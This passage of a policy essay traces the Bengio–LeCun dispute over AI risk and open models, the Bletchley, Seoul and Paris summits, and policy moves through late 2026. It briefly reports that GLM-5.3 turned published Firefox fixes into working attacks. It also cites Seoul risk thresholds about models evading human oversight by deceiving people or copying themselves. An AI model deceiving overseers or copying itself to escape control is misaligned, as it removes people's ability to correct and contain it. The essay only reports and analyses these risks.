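Nathan Lambert, a researcher who favours open models, thought people had exaggerated the danger. He judged GLM-5.3 to be the first open model to match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026 with warnings of severe consequences if such abilities spread. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. By the end of October, after a wave of serious software flaws had come to light, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about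 open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted to being "nervous about it". *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) gives some reason for concern, showing that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

So far, open models seem to have made familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent without causing the disaster that some people feared. This is reassuring about hacking, but we can infer little from it about biological weapons, because a company can often repair software in days, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. LeCun thinks people hugely overestimate the biological danger because a recipe for a weapon is easy to get but the weapon is very hard to make. A model that could guide someone through making the weapon would undermine his argument.

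### Do warnings serve the companies that sell closed models?

The argument divided companies in July 2026. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign.

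On 22 November LeCun wrote on X that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", and called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism", according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei telling the US Senate in 2023 that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights. The experts on the safety report agreed with Amodei on that specific point.

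LeCun traced the supposed campaign back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Amodei was OpenAI's research vice-president at the time. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) reports that Cornell researchers later tested how believable the model's output was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of a smaller version that was already public. This supports LeCun's complaint that some warnings have been exaggerated, but it doesn't show that they were insincere.

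Amodei had already answered the accusation in a July post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

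Anthropic sells access to closed models and could profit from restrictions on open ones. But so could Google and OpenAI, and they signed the letter. The charge of self-interest fits Bengio even less well, since he runs a non-profit and has no chatbot to sell. In any case, a warning can be true whatever a company's motive for giving it.

LeCun could make a stronger objection to Amodei's proposal, which is that the same tests could affect open and closed models very differently. A closed model with dangerous knowledge of biology might pass because its developer filters the answers and watches for suspicious users. An open model with the same knowledge would have to remain safe after someone removed its safeguards. For the most capable models, a safety test could therefore amount to a ban on open release unless developers learn to build safeguards that users cannot remove.

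## Did the summit turn from safety to action, and why?

The first summit, at Bletchley Park, focused mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, but the official text of the Paris summit barely mentioned them. The French government had planned much of this change long before Bengio and LeCun spoke in Paris. It agreed with LeCun on some points, but it also wanted investment and independence from American companies.

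### From Bletchley to Paris

The British government convened the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", according to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that these models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

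The organisers of the Seoul summit in May 2024 dropped "safety" from the name and added innovation and inclusion to the aims, as Pouget noted in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024). But ministers made more specific plans about safety than they had at Bletchley. They agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A model might cross a threshold if it could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China attended the summit but did not sign the agreement.

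At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies, including LeCun's employer Meta, each promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each framework would explain which risks the company considered intolerable, how it would tell whether a model was close to posing them, and what it would do then. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

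| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Safe development of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Serving the public interest and narrowing digital divides |
| Participation | 28 countries and the EU, with a few companies | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement | Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries |
| Main results | Declaration on severe risks; Bengio's report; Britain's AI Safety Institute | Plan for risk thresholds; companies' promise to publish frameworks | Paris statement; a public-interest foundation; a coalition on AI's environmental impact; investment pledges |

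Many companies kept their promise, some of them only in the last days before the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with published frameworks. By then, the number of companies that had made the promise had grown from sixteen to twenty. But according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the French organisers left any follow-up out of the summit programme. Governments therefore lost a chance to ask the remaining companies for their frameworks and to compare those already published.

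### What happened at the summit

President Emmanuel Macron announced that private investors had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France. The United Arab Emirates was to provide €30 to €50 billion of this for a data-centre campus, and the Canadian firm Brookfield another €20 billion. Macron promoted France's plentiful nuclear electricity with the slogan "Plug, baby, plug", a play on Donald Trump's "Drill, baby, drill", Axios reported. He also called on the EU to simplify its rules. The European Commission announced its own €200 billion investment plan.

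Governments, philanthropists and companies also launched Current AI, a foundation that pays for public datasets and open-source tools, with $400 million. The chairman of the French parliament's foreign affairs committee had spoken of €2.5 billion over five years, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). The private pledges to France were more than 250 times as large as the foundation's starting fund.

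Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The American vice-president, JD Vance, said "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). He had come to talk about opportunity, and he warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders they met in private cared more about getting data centres built than about safety. OpenAI had an interest in those data centres, but the leaders' public speeches were consistent with what its executives said.

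Bengio's report had a small official place at the summit. The organisers put it under "trust in AI", one of five themes with sessions running in parallel. The others were the public interest, work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The agenda did not mention the possibility of losing control of AI. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, said there was "no evidence of that risk today". RUSI reported that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, later described the report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules".

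### Fu Ying and Bengio

The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, gave the report more attention at a side event, where Bengio shared a panel with Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. She thanked him for a "very, very long" document. She said the Chinese translation came to about 400 pages and that she had not finished it, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*.

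After the jokes, Fu and Bengio argued seriously about openness. Fu said that open-source AI makes it easier to find and fix problems, and that the secrecy of the big American AI companies made people nervous. Bengio answered that criminals could misuse open systems, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. Fu argued much as LeCun did, but she had a national interest in openness, since China's best-known model was open and its American rivals were mostly closed.

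Fu Ying was less dismissive of the report than the headlines suggested. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an account from her own university, she described its conclusion that the decisions of societies and governments will determine AI's future as "particularly thought provoking". She also recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt in 2019 that machines were more likely to gain the upper hand if countries used advanced AI against each other. She blamed poor cooperation on American efforts to block China's technological progress. Bengio and Fu both thought that rivalry between states made AI more dangerous, and the summit did little to reduce that rivalry.

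### What governments signed, and who refused

Fifty-eight countries, including France, India and China, signed the Paris statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The youth-led campaign group Encode complained of the statement's "conspicuous erasure of safety risks". The full text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, shows that the complaint is only partly right.

The signatories did write about safety. They wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and said that its benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety", and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* is therefore wrong to claim that Paris ignored the earlier promises "entirely".

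But the signatories did not ask whether anyone had kept those promises, and they did not mention the thresholds planned in Seoul, catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control. The only risks they named as such were those to "information integrity", such as disinformation. They did not mention Bengio's report, though 30 countries had backed it. They did reaffirm a commitment to create a UN scientific panel on AI, which Bengio would later co-chair. They also promised solutions "focusing on open AI models", which was closer to what LeCun wanted.

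Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons. The British government said the statement did not do enough to define how the world should govern AI or to address national security. The American government published no comparable explanation. Vance's speech suggests that it disliked the idea of international rules, and he also warned other countries against working with authoritarian regimes, which most listeners took to mean China. In an unofficial account, *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi claimed that American negotiators first demanded cuts to the safety language and then refused to sign because of the wording on diversity and inclusion.

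The British government was growing keener on rapid AI adoption, although its objection sounds like Bengio's. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the BBC that it would be dangerous for Britain to fall behind. Within days the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### Critics and defenders

Many people shared Bengio's complaint that the summit had "missed this opportunity". According to Euronews (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic used almost the same words. He also wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI, which is hard to combine with slowing the race. The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, called France "dangerously wrong" to dismiss the safety report.

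Others welcomed the wider agenda. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in Paris against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the United Nations. The trade union leader Christy Hoffman said many millions of workers might lose their jobs to AI within five years. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, credited the summit with making AI's use of energy and resources a subject of international politics. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the opening keynote, wanted governments to be guided by "science, not science fiction" and to combine guardrails with innovation.

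These are good reasons to add subjects to a summit, but not to remove severe risks from it. The governments' declaration at Bletchley had already mentioned employment, bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm. Bengio's report also covered job losses and privacy, and he said before the summit that he "completely" embraced the organisers' wish to spread AI's benefits to poorer countries.

Some supporters of the wider agenda were also disappointed. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute in New York, had hoped the summit would focus on the public interest, but feared that the "false urgency" of an AI arms race would eclipse that focus and serve "narrow industry interests". The size of the investment pledges supports their fear. Paris gave workers and poorer countries more attention than Bletchley had, but most of the money pledged was for data centres.

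### Why the agenda changed

The dispute between Bengio and LeCun cannot explain the timing of the turn from safety to action. They were already arguing in public before Bletchley, and LeCun ridiculed that summit, yet the governments there warned of catastrophe.

France had also chosen its direction well before the Paris summit. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France, eight months before Trump returned to office and DeepSeek released R1. By July 2024, Pouget wrote, France had given severe risks a lower priority to promote openness and innovation. French officials suspected that American rules justified by such risks would protect American companies from competitors. France had also nearly caused the EU's AI Act to fail when it tried to weaken the rules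 for powerful models.

LeCun had a formal role in French policy at this time as one of the fifteen members of the government's Artificial Intelligence Commission, which Bouverot chaired with Philippe Aghion. *Our AI* (2024), the commission's report, includes him in its membership list. It rejects "horror scenarios" and states that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". It also recommends an open ecosystem of AI developers as a source of competition, innovation and security. Both positions are consistent with LeCun's own views.

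This is the best evidence that LeCun influenced the summit, but it is not strong. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, also sat on the commission and had a direct commercial interest in openness. The report represented a majority consensus, so it doesn't show what LeCun contributed. The commission also proposed a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, which sounds more like Bengio. Even the commission's line about the end of humanity concerns only "today's" systems, and most of the experts on Bengio's report agreed that those could not escape human control. Macron had also been promoting openness in AI since at least 2018, according to Pouget.

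LeCun may have mattered more as an employer, because two of Mistral's three founders came from the Meta laboratory in Paris that he had helped to establish. Macron would have had a smaller AI industry to promote without companies like Mistral.

Bouverot spoke openly about the economic motive. Five days before the summit, she told French members of parliament that the aim was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She wanted a "third way", different from the American and Chinese approaches, based on smaller open-source models for specific uses. When a member suggested that the word "efficient" in a session title echoed Trump's new department of government efficiency, she replied that the organisers had chosen the titles well before then.

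Trump's return helps explain Vance's speech and the American refusal to sign, since the previous administration had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul. DeepSeek's success made French officials more confident in a plan they already had. Bouverot told the same hearing that it proved open source could be a cheaper and more agile path for newcomers. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, attributed the turn to French ambition, the open-source movement and DeepSeek. LeCun was a leading figure in the open-source movement, so he bears some of the responsibility. But French ambition came first, and it was why Macron's government found open source so attractive.

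LeCun, Macron and Vance all opposed heavy regulation, but they had different goals. LeCun wants researchers everywhere to share models so that no country or company controls them. Macron wanted AI companies and data centres in France. Vance wanted the United States to stay ahead, which is nearly the opposite of LeCun's goal.

The scientific dispute probably made the turn easier to defend. Bouverot said she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed, and there was none on loss of control. If LeCun and most other sceptics had shared Bengio's fears, she would have found it harder to leave the subject off the agenda, though Macron would still have wanted the investment.

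### Since Paris

India hosted the next summit in Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said he did not expect a treaty but hoped such meetings would help countries coordinate informally. He thinks an agreement is in countries' rational interest because each wants the others to follow rules, as with nuclear weapons.

The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel in 2025, and Bengio led its first report with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, according to Mila. They presented their preliminary findings ahead of a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to a UN transcript. The panel gave Bengio a new platform, and because it has a standing mandate to assess AI, its work does not depend on what the next summit's host wants to discuss.

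Some American states have turned the Seoul promise into law. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

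Pressure to slow down came from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. He opposed a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed that governments should be able to block risky training, and that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

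LeCun, who expects AI to improve gradually, rejected the calls for a slowdown when he spoke in Seoul in October. Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). LeCun has made a similar accusation about Amodei's warnings on open models.

Trump has moved somewhat from the position Vance took in Paris. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither side gave details. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in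 military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Britain now wants the kind of agreement it found missing in Paris. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction, a possibility the Paris signatories had not mentioned. He has indicated that a British AI law should wait until countries agree on principles.
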